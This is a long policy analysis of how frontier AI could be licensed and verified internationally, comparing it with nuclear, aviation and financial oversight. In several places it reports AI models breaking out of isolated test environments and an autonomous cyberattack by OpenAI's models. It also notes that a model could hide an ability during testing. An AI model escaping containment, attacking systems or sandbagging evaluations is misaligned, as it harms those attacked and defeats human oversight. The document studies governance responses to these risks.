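Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each of them and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are fair reasons, but outsiders therefore cannot ask the organisations when they were told or whether they agree that the effects were minimal.

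Anthropic was also slow to discover the more serious break-ins. It began its review after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's first report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but overlooked another set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it contained the fourth break-in, which dated from January.

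Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no other case as severe. No inspector could read so many transcripts, so regulators would also need AI models to search them, and would have to check how often those models miss incidents, for example by planting known ones among the transcripts.

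The January case came to light because Anthropic was preparing for an outside review, which is evidence that such reviews are useful even before the reviewers arrive. One company's disclosure also led another to search its records. If regulators shared incident reports quickly, each could order its own developers to look for the same fault within days. This would probably detect more faults than a visit from reviewers every few years.

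Anthropic disclosed most of this voluntarily, so a developer that publishes less does not necessarily have fewer incidents. Axios reported that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, three leading Chinese developers, publish no safety framework. Reviewers who compared countries by their published incidents would rank the most secretive countries as the safest.

### What outsiders could verify

Verification is most advanced for large physical things. The biggest data centres cost billions of dollars and are visible from space, and Brundage thinks tracking the ten largest may be very feasible. Tracking the top hundred would be much harder. Inspectors can also count chips and compare the total with sales records, although no international body collects such figures.

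The amount of computation is harder to establish, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors can make a simple estimate by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of capacity used and the time they ran. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of capacity for 30 days, perform about 10²⁵ operations. If the developer declares only 6 × 10²⁴, inspectors should ask about the rest. But if they know only that the chips ran at between 30 and 50 per cent of capacity, the total could be from 8 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵, a range wide enough for a developer to hide a sizeable training run.

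A more exact method is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals, and the checkers choose some of the intervals at random. They rerun those intervals with the declared code and data on a small computer cluster that both sides trust, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. If the developer has lied about 5 per cent of the intervals, checking 60 intervals would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one lie. Researchers have tried such methods on small models, but they still have to deal with tiny differences between chips and with data that a developer has designed to deceive the checkers.

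Baker and colleagues combine such methods into six layers, any one of which could in principle expose a violation by itself. One layer uses security features built into the chips to record what they do. Two more use devices attached from outside, which either intercept data passing between chips or measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips over several months.

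Baker and colleagues found in July 2025 that the verification measures that rely on people needed relatively little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical measures until much more research was done. They also warned that verification could leak secrets and concentrate power.

| What reviewers want to check | Method | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power records, visits | Exists |
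| Number of chips | Sales records, inspectors' counts | Exists; international reporting is a proposal |
| Total computation | Developer's logs | Exists, but relies on honest logs |
| Declared training run | Rerunning random parts of it | Prototype, tried on small models |
| Use of chips | Built-in security features | Some features are in use; verification between states is a proposal |
| Use of chips | Network taps and power sensors that both states trust | Proposal, with some components available |
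| Undeclared activity | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Exists, with uncertain effectiveness |
| Security practice | Audits and simulated attacks | Exists |
| Developer's safety argument | Review by an independent organisation | Exists, mostly voluntary |
| Regulator's files | Visit by foreign officials | Exists for nuclear power; a proposal for AI |

Security practice is one of the easier things to inspect. Anthropic says it has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. An inspector can count the accounts and try to send a file out of a cluster. A developer could pass both checks even if someone had already stolen the weights.

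Independent review of a developer's safety argument has also begun. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report. If a regulator required both documents, foreign reviewers could check whether the regulator had acted on the disagreements between them.

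None of these methods measures danger directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that verifying a ban on dangerous AI would be ideal, but that people understand the dangers too poorly to do it. It focuses instead on checking that chips are not being used for large training runs. That approach is sensible for a treaty that limits such runs, but a licensing system permits them under conditions, so its reviewers also need to know whether the developer met them.

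### Evaluating a whole state

Peer reviewers could borrow a method that safeguards inspectors use to deal with incomplete information. About once a year, the IAEA evaluates each state's nuclear programme by comparing what the state has declared, what inspectors have found and what other sources report. A lie is harder to sustain if it has to fit all three. Krawec examined 24 tools used in these evaluations and asked what their AI counterparts would be and how feasible they would be to introduce.

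The most promising option for outside reviewers was a database of public information. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Independent researchers could build one for AI without permission from any government or company. Krawec rated voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible, since they already publish some information about new models. Krawec gave a low rating to a compulsory list of all the hardware in a data centre, because no international body has the power to demand it.

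A peer review team could use such a database before visiting the host country. If the host's register listed two large training runs but public sources showed four new data centres, each big enough for such a run, the reviewers could ask about the difference at the start of their visit. The database would be weaker on China, where companies and officials publish less, and it would rarely reveal an internal model. But it would be cheap, and the host could not veto it.

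### Whether peer review needs verification beneath it

Nuclear safety review is mostly done without verification, which is tolerable because a state can hardly hide a power reactor and gains little by misleading other regulators about it.

A frontier AI developer can keep a model secret, and a government in a race may gain by helping. Reviewers therefore have much less reason to trust what the host country shows them.

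Verification would help reviewers find out whether the host country's list of data centres and training runs is complete, but it would show little about whether the regulator is competent. Officials could have exact figures for every training run and still approve whatever a company wanted, and reviewers would notice only if they read the regulator's files and talked to its staff. Countries that trust one another could therefore start reviewing each other's regulators as soon as those regulators exist, without waiting for new chips or sensors. The United States and China would also need verification, since neither is likely to slow down based on a report that covers only the models the other has chosen to declare.

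Brundage doubts that outsiders could easily tell whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research. He adds that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or minutes. A foreign team that visits for twelve days every few years will not see such changes happen, and counting chips will not reveal them. Only people or monitoring systems permanently inside the company could catch them, and these would have to belong to the national regulator. Foreign reviewers could at least check that these monitors are in place, have access to internal models, and report what they find to the regulator.

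## Whether a failing regulator could be corrected in time

If a national AI regulator starts approving applications without checking the developers' tests, any licence it grants may be a bad one until somebody corrects the problem. The outcome depends on how long the correction takes and how many models developers build in the meantime.

### From fault to remedy

The table sets out two timelines. The nuclear timeline assumes the fault appears in September 2025, just after the state sent its report to the other parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It also assumes that fixing the fault requires a new law and that the state acts as quickly as Japan did after its 2016 mission. The AI timeline follows California after an attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026.

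| Step | Nuclear peer review | California |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | September 2025 | July 2026 |
| Report | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Review | April 2029 | Autumn 2026 |
| Advice | April 2029 | 18 November 2026 |
| New law | 2030 | None by early December 2026 |
| Enforcement | Mid-2033 | None by early December 2026 |

The nuclear remedy takes nearly eight years, long enough for a regulator that grants a licence every two months to grant about 47. If the fault appeared just before the 2028 report, the remedy would still take about five years. Some faults need no new law, and officials may correct those within months, or even while writing the report.

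California moved much faster. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). By 24 August OpenAI was asking the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state published recommendations from officials and outside experts. They called for safety standards set by the state, independent checks throughout training and use, wider incident reporting, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

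The advice came four months after the fault. But the weakness was in the law, so nobody had to overcome a regulator that denied having a problem. The legislature still has to turn the advice into legal duties.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench a bad policy, but waiting leaves people exposed. The report presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws. Taking time to gather evidence is reasonable as long as somebody can change the rules soon after it arrives.

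### Three years of new models

The Convention's parties will next meet in April 2029, but in autumn 2026 frontier models arrived weeks apart. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, about two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. Mowshowitz had just examined Argon's safety documents, and complained in *AI #192* (2026) that Carbon had largely invalidated the work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

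Development inside the companies is at least as fast. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2. At that pace, one company would produce about 24 internal models between two review meetings.

AI development has also sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. AP (2026) reported an outside estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. When the pace doubles, more changes between a regulator's reviews, much as if the reviews were twice as far apart.

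*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor by itself as early as summer 2027. That would be nearly two years before the next meeting. Hashim, Irwin and Ford still think it is premature to give up on legislation. They report that a revised FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, now includes a federal minimum standard and treats self-improving AI as a separate catastrophic risk.

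However, a regulator's faults often last longer than any model. A regulator that lacks staff or cannot refuse a powerful company will probably still have that problem three years later, so a review held then can find it. A slow review is therefore useful, but it comes too late for the models the regulator has already approved.

### What happens to a compute threshold

A threshold fixed in law becomes out of date even if the regulator does its job well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the test results of 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then estimated how much less computation a given capability needs as algorithms improve. In their equation,

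C = k ln F + b,

As algorithms improve, the number of operations needed to train a model to a fixed capability falls by a factor of about six each year. That factor is e^(0.297/0.168), where 0.297 is the yearly rise in the measure of algorithm quality and 0.168 is the central estimate of how much extra computation raises capability.

At a sixfold reduction each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two and 4.6 × 10²³ after three. With chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 per cent of capacity, completing the operations in 30 days would take about 96,000 chips today. After three years it would take about 450, which a small company could rent.

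The estimate is very uncertain. The yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50, so the figure after three years could be between 10²⁶ (no change) and 8 × 10²⁰. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. The developer with 450 chips may therefore benefit less than the calculation implies.

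If the factor of six is right, lawmakers would have to halve the threshold every four to five months to keep covering models of the same capability. The law would then cover more and more developers, many of them building ordinary models with older methods.

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This makes the problem more urgent because SB 53 uses that number to define a frontier model. A developer need not publish the law's safety report when it releases a model below the threshold. Anthropic is probably still subject to SB 53, since one model above the threshold is enough, but a rival that reached the same capability using only runs below it would have no obligations under the law.

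Commentators disagree about how much this matters. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it really bad news for international agreements that rely on checking computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" models and that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more computation. If so, the threshold still covers the most dangerous models for now, though better algorithms will allow equally dangerous models to be trained below it.

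An early draft of California's SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer so that the law would keep up with technology, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators later removed this power, among other changes to satisfy opponents, according to a later analysis. State officials can now recommend a new definition each year, but the legislature has to pass it.

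The EU's AI Act is easier to adjust, because the European Commission can change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations or designate a model below it. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would drop below the threshold in about 15 months, so the Commission will probably need these powers soon.

### What the licence should cover

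A legislature could attach the licence to any of five things.

| Object of the licence | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | The regulator can refuse before the model exists | Nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do |
| Model | The regulator can test the finished product | Someone could steal the weights while it decides |
| Each update | The regulator sees improvements made after the first approval | The number of decisions could overwhelm it |
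| Data centre | Large sites are few and hard to hide | The same chips serve harmless and dangerous work |
| Developer | One licence covers experiments, internal models and updates | The regulator relies heavily on the company's own procedures |

Licensing individual training runs has become less effective because much progress now comes from outside those runs. After the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan warns that limits based on pretraining would also have to account for this second stage. Developers also run many experiments to find better algorithms, each of which can be far too small to need a licence.

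A licence for data centres could also cover the experiments run in them. METR attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more chips to test their ideas. On that reasoning, a regulator could slow development by limiting how much of a data centre a company may use for research. To enforce the limit, it would need detailed records of how the company uses its chips.

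Licensing each update would be closer to how developers work, but a regulator can't examine every small correction. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a modified version of a large model only if the extra training cost more than $10 million and exceeded a compute threshold set by a state agency. A cheap update can still be dangerous, for example if it removes a safeguard.

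It is probably best to license mainly the developer, because a company's size and spending change more slowly than its models. A proposed California ballot initiative takes this approach. It would create a state commission to regulate companies above certain sizes whose systems exceed a capability threshold defined by the commission (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). The initiative's text, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, sets size tests that include spending more than $500 million a year on AI research, having more than 500 employees working on AI, and training with more than 10²⁶ operations. The commission could adjust the last figure without waiting for the legislature. A small company with an unusually good algorithm could still avoid regulation, so a developer licence needs a capability test that applies to every developer.

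### Changes that need approval

Nuclear regulators solved a similar problem by letting operators make minor changes themselves. Under section 50.59 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, the operator compares each proposed change with the safety analysis that supported its licence. It must ask the commission first if the change would alter the licence's technical limits, more than minimally increase the likelihood or severity of an accident, create the possibility of a new kind of accident, or depart from the approved method of calculating safety. Otherwise the operator may go ahead, but it must record its reasons and report such changes to the commission at least every two years.

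Under industry guidance that the NRC accepts, an increase in the radiation dose from an accident is "minimal" if it uses up no more than a tenth of the remaining margin below the limit. If the limit is 250 millisieverts and the calculated dose is 50, the margin is 200, so the operator may add up to 20 without asking the NRC.

Operators can still misjudge a change. Southern California Edison installed new steam generators at its San Onofre plant after deciding that most of the design changes did not need the NRC's approval. A tube leaked in January 2012, after less than a year of use. Inspections then found unexpected wear in many other tubes, and the company closed the plant for good in 2013.

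An AI regulator could not copy the numerical part of this rule. No one can calculate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, so no one can say what a tenth of the margin would be. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the field lacks even a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement. A rule that required approval for any gain of five points could be too strict for one model and too lax for another.

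OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before its later training, and a lower loss is better. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned against relying on loss alone. According to the Japanese site oaoage (2026), Kaplan's figures give Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet almost the same loss, although they scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A change rule based on loss would have missed most of the progress between these models, and developers could also change the figure by measuring loss differently.

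The non-numerical parts of the nuclear rule would be easier to adapt. A regulator could require approval before a developer gives a model internet access, removes a safeguard, changes an approved test or lets a model help train its successor with little human control. Inspectors can check for these changes without measuring the model's capability. The developer could make other changes without approval and report them monthly. A routine update that didn't need approval could still unexpectedly give the model a dangerous skill, so testing would have to continue between approvals.

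### Weights that no one can recall

A regulator that wrongly approves a model running only on the developer's servers can later order the developer to switch it off. If it wrongly approves a release of weights, it can fine the company and ask websites to delete their copies, but people keep the copies they have downloaded and can train the safeguards out of them. Successfully correcting the regulator at that point will only prevent later bad releases.

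The permanence of a published model has benefits too. Researchers can keep studying it even if its developer goes bankrupt, and defenders can use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. An old model also becomes less dangerous as people repair the flaws it can exploit. These are good reasons to allow many releases, but the regulator has to weigh them before each release.

Requiring developers to offer a model as a hosted service for six months before publishing its weights could help. Suppose, for illustration, that users and researchers find half of a model's serious flaws in the first three months of hosted use and half of the remainder in the next three. The regulator would then know of three-quarters of the flaws when it decided whether to allow publication. The delay would be costly for companies such as Mistral, because a model loses much of its commercial value in six months. The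 regulator would also learn little about misuse that becomes possible only when users can alter the weights.

### Faster forms of review

Review could be much faster than the nuclear timetable. A state could host a standing team of foreign reviewers, who would work beside the regulator all year and question a decision within days. The team would need reliable information from inside the companies, which the outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit could provide. These evaluators would come from several organisations, verify safety practices and report incidents, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) reports that Amodei wants legislation to require such evaluators.

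Reviewers who are given access to evidence may not be allowed to share it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to remove non-public information from the report. To avoid helping other developers, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the report omitted evidence. Foreign reviewers working under the same terms might know that a regulator was failing but be unable to prove it to their own governments. Standing teams of six reviewers for each of ten developers would also take 60 scarce experts away from other work, and after a few years some might become too friendly with the officials they were reviewing.

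Reviews triggered by incidents would need fewer people. A serious break-in, for example, could require the regulator to open its files to foreign reviewers within a month. California had recommendations four months after the attack, which suggests that an incident can also make politicians act. But companies would have a stronger reason to keep quiet about incidents. Some incidents also take months to discover, and a review would come too late if the first one were a catastrophe.

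Capability thresholds would keep the rules current as algorithms improve, because they apply to what a model can do, however little computation it took to train. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. To test for this ability, researchers can ask novices to carry out a simulated part of the work, some with the model and some without, and compare their success. Such trials cost far more than counting the operations used in training, and may take longer than the time between two model releases. A model could also hide an ability during the test.

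If the regulator licensed the developer's procedures instead, the company could test and approve most updates itself, much as a nuclear operator does under section 50.59. This would require little of the regulator and would not delay harmless corrections. But procedures can fail as models improve. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* concluded that Anthropic had made the right decision about that model, but that its process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. A regulator that had approved the process a year earlier might not notice the problem until a bad model had passed.

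Regulators could also use AI. Models can compare a 500-page application with the developer's records in hours, rerun tests after every update and look for decisions that contradict earlier ones. The regulator would have to pay for a lot of computation, and the best tool might belong to a company it regulates. A model could overlook faults in a closely related model, so officials would need systems from several developers and people who can check the answers. Even then, AI would do little to shorten the wait between advice and an enforceable new law, which accounts for more than half of the nuclear timeline.

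## Choosing what to add to national licences and peer review

National licences and peer review leave gaps in all four conditions, and the possible additions would fill different gaps. The mildest takes no authority from any state, while the strongest would take away a state's power to decide whether a company on its soil may train a model. Most of these additions already exist in other industries.

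### An insurer that the developers own

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, Lawfare, 2026) proposes that frontier developers put their own money into a mutual insurer, which is an insurer owned by its customers. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. The article argues that courts are too slow and badly equipped to do this work, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement between lawyers, so no expert finds out what went wrong.

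Sharing losses can make a company less careful. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and reduces expected losses by $300 million. A company that pays for its own accidents will buy it. If six companies share all losses equally, each saves only $50 million from its own safeguard, so none has a reason to buy one. But each company's safeguard would save the other five a total of $250 million, so they have a strong reason to send inspectors and charge a careless member more. The insurer therefore works only if each company's premium depends on how it behaves.

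American reactor owners have a mutual insurer that considers INPO's grades, and federal law makes every operator contribute after a serious accident at any plant. The total available is roughly $16 billion. AI developers would pay for a similar scheme themselves, so it would cost governments little. It would make some companies stricter and detect some of their failures, but it would not check for weak regulators.

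The main objection is that the least careful developer has the most to gain by staying out. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports on a similar plan, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Expulsion from FINRA matters because the law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it. Without such a law, an expelled AI company could carry on as before.

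### Reviews that a state cannot decline

States could agree in advance to a review every two or three years, with a published report and a fixed follow-up date. The reviewed state would have no vote on the findings. This would mainly improve detection, since a bad regulator could no longer avoid review by not inviting reviewers.

Suppose reviewers notice 60 per cent of the failing regulators they visit, but only 50 per cent of failing regulators invite them. Reviewers then detect 30 per cent of all failing regulators, and if governments correct 10 per cent of what they detect, review removes 3 per cent of the danger. Making reviews compulsory doubles that to 6 per cent. If publication also raised the share that governments correct to 30 per cent, the figure would be 18 per cent. Publication would therefore matter more than compulsion, though the two together would still leave 82 per cent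 of the danger.

Besides the EU's nuclear reviews, the best precedent is the anti-bribery convention of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Countries that join the convention must accept reviews and cannot veto the reports. In 2006 Britain halted an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia, citing national security. Two years later the reviewers published a report that severely criticised Britain's outdated bribery laws and warned that other countries' businesses might need to be more careful in dealing with British companies. Parliament passed a new Bribery Act in 2010, but the Saudi investigation stayed closed.

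An AI version would cost little money, but it would take up the time of scarce experts. Its weakness, which the Saudi case exposed, is that a government can accept published criticism of its laws and still refuse to reopen a decision it considers a matter of national security. Governments may come to see many decisions about frontier AI that way.

### Aviation's compulsory audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, goes further because its auditors measure regulators against common standards. It began offering voluntary audits with confidential results in 1996 and made the audits compulsory in 1999. The auditors examine whether a state has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines, and ICAO publishes scores for each state. It also publishes a warning if a state does not quickly fix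 a serious danger that ICAO has found.

ICAO's member states can ground aircraft, although ICAO itself cannot. Under the treaty that created ICAO, states have to recognise one another's certificates only if these meet its minimum standards. After auditors found serious problems in Thailand in early 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States later downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand set up a new regulator that year and made its airlines reapply for their certificates. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017, less than three years after the audit. This is a much better record of correcting problems than Japan's nuclear regulator had before Fukushima.

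Audits of this kind can still miss a failure in a well-regarded regulator. The American aviation authority scored well, yet it let Boeing do much of the work of certifying its own 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Other regulators corrected the mistake only after the second crash, when China and the European Union grounded the model within days, before the United States did.

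For frontier AI, audits would improve detection and give other states grounds to act. They would need a permanent staff of auditors and an agreed standard, which does not exist yet. The main objection is that banning an airline keeps its aircraft out of a country, but refusing to buy a foreign AI model does not stop someone from using it to attack that country's hospitals.

### Lists that make money more expensive

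The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries founded it in 1989, and it is not based on a treaty. Experts from other governments assess whether each state has the right laws and whether those laws work in practice. A state with poor results usually gets about a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF may put it on a public "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring.

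The FATF doesn't impose fines, but listing a country gets its finance minister's attention sooner than written criticism from foreign regulators would. Banks elsewhere check customers from a listed country more closely, which makes payments slower and loans more expensive. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its annual output.

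The United Arab Emirates is a useful case because it may also become an important host of AI data centres. Assessors visited in 2019, the FATF listed the country in March 2022, and it left the list in February 2024 after stepping up its enforcement. The economic pressure seems to have worked, but more than four years passed between the visit and the country's removal from the list.

An AI version of grey-listing would legally require cloud companies, chip suppliers and insurers to take extra care with developers from listed states. It would mainly help get those states' failings corrected. It would also hurt people who had done nothing wrong, as financial grey-listing does when banks drop charities and small firms in a listed country to avoid trouble.

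A more serious objection is that powerful states tend to avoid being listed. In its 2016 assessment, the FATF gave the United States the lowest possible grade for transparency about who owns companies, but it never listed the country. An AI list that could include the United Arab Emirates but never the United States or China would leave out the regulators that matter most.

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

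Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose combining the aviation and finance models. A new international organisation would certify a state's whole system for regulating AI, and the state would license companies. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states, and would not export advanced chips or other key inputs to those states. According to Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the scheme would cover models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations.

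The threat of losing trade would give states a reason to start licensing and to repair a regulator that had lost its certificate. That would help with coverage and correction, and with strictness too if the standard were high enough. Trade measures have worked this way before. The 1987 Montreal Protocol banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

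The same treaty also shows where certification would be hard to enforce. In 1993 its members decided that it was not feasible to ban goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a solvent. A customs officer would find it even harder to tell whether an engineer had designed a car with help from an uncertified model. Certification would be easier to enforce on direct access to a model and on chips.

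Belfield prefers to focus on chips. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation. This would put strong pressure on countries that import their chips, but little on the United States, and less and less on China as its own chips improve. China would also have reason to see the scheme as a disguised American embargo, because the United States already restricts which chips China can buy.

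### International checks on computation

Under any of these arrangements, a state could still hide a data centre. International inspectors could reduce that risk by counting chips and checking how companies use them. Belfield would start by giving every advanced chip a unique number and a registry entry, then trace its owners and carry out random audits. Inspections would require a state to let foreigners into some of its most valuable buildings, a larger concession than opening a regulator's files.

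The history of nuclear inspections suggests that such inspectors need the right to look beyond what a state declares. In the 1980s the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, some of it at the same site. Inspectors learned the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then drew up a stronger agreement that gives it access to more places and information, but states can choose whether to accept it.

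Checks on computation would improve coverage and detection without making any licence stricter. They would be expensive, and developers would fear losing secrets. They would also become less useful if better algorithms let companies train dangerous models on fewer chips.

### An international body that approves training runs

The most far-reaching proposals let an international body make the decision itself. Scholefield and colleagues describe several. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would allow only a multinational consortium to develop models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Tolga Bilge would reserve models above 10²³ for a similar joint laboratory and ban all models above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so Bilge's ban would start at about 25 per cent more computation than GPT-4 used.

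Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit large projects and could pause them. The treaty is less drastic because companies would go on developing the models. But Scholefield and colleagues also quote Britain's institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. An international body would have to rely on the same imperfect tests as a national regulator.

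States sometimes hand over licensing to a shared authority. Since 2014 the European Central Bank has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, and it can withdraw the licence of any bank there. In 2018 it closed an Estonian bank, Versobank, over serious failures in its controls on money laundering. Governments agreed to this arrangement after a financial crisis had shown how expensive one another's weak supervisors could be, and they already shared a currency and a court.

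Central approval would help with all four conditions. If each of five national regulators had a 10 per cent chance of making a grave error in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41 per cent. A single body no better than any of them would have a 10 per cent chance. If a developer needed both a national licence and international approval, and the two authorities erred independently, the chance of a grave error in at least one of the five states would fall to about 5 per cent.

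Two authorities would also stop more harmless projects. If each independently and wrongly refused 10 per cent of safe applications, together they would refuse 19 per cent, and some of those models might have helped to find new medicines. A single body could fall under the influence of one government or company, and no developer or state could then go elsewhere for a better decision. This is the strongest argument against a single body, apart from the United States and China both being unlikely to accept one soon.

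### A developer in three states

These options are easiest to compare in a single case. A company has its headquarters in state A, trains its models in a rented data centre in state B and sells them to customers in state C. The regulator in A has approved every application so far. It now licenses a large training run after reading only the company's summary, although the company's previous model repeatedly broke out of its test environment.

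With only national licensing and peer review, B assumes that A has checked the model, and C first hears of it when the company offers it for sale. The next foreign review of A's regulator is two years away.

| Addition | Effect on the training run in B | Effect on sales in C | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual insurer | Its inspectors can demand safeguards if the company is a member | C can require insurance | The company may not join |
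| Compulsory published reviews | None, unless a review of A is due | C can read the last report and test the model harder | Nobody has to follow the advice |
| Audits like ICAO's | None directly | C can stop recognising A's licences | The company can still use the model itself |
| Listing like the FATF's | The data centre's owner must take extra care with companies from A | C's businesses must do the same | Listing A may take years |
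| Jurisdictional certification | B must refuse to supply computing power if A has no certificate | C bans the model | A may keep its certificate too long |
| Checks on computation | Inspectors find the run and estimate its size | C learns that the model exists | Nobody has judged whether the model is safe |
| International approval | The body can refuse it | There is no model to sell | Someone in B must enforce the refusal |

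Because State C has the customers, it could demand a licence from a regulator it trusts, whatever State A had decided. But this would not help if the company kept the model for its own research, or if thieves stole the weights before the sale.

State B is in a better position because it can stop the run while it is happening. To do this, it needs a domestic law that covers every large run on its territory, including those of foreign companies, but it doesn't need a treaty. However, B earns rent from the data centre and might bear very little of the harm. If C could press only one of the other two governments, it should probably choose B. It could offer B a share of the model's benefits, or threaten to keep out models trained in B's data centres.

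The insurer has one advantage in this case because it follows the company across borders. Its inspectors would have the same contract in A, B and C.

### Who wants international control

In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio asked the United Nations Security Council to support licensing. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*). In his speech, published on his website as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for licences like those in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, together with compulsory liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe both to train and to deploy. Bengio did not say who should issue the licences, so his proposal could work with national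 regulators or an international one.

Two days earlier, the leaders of Norway and Finland had published a joint call with other governments. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. This wording does not commit members to creating the institution, and the call does not mention licences.

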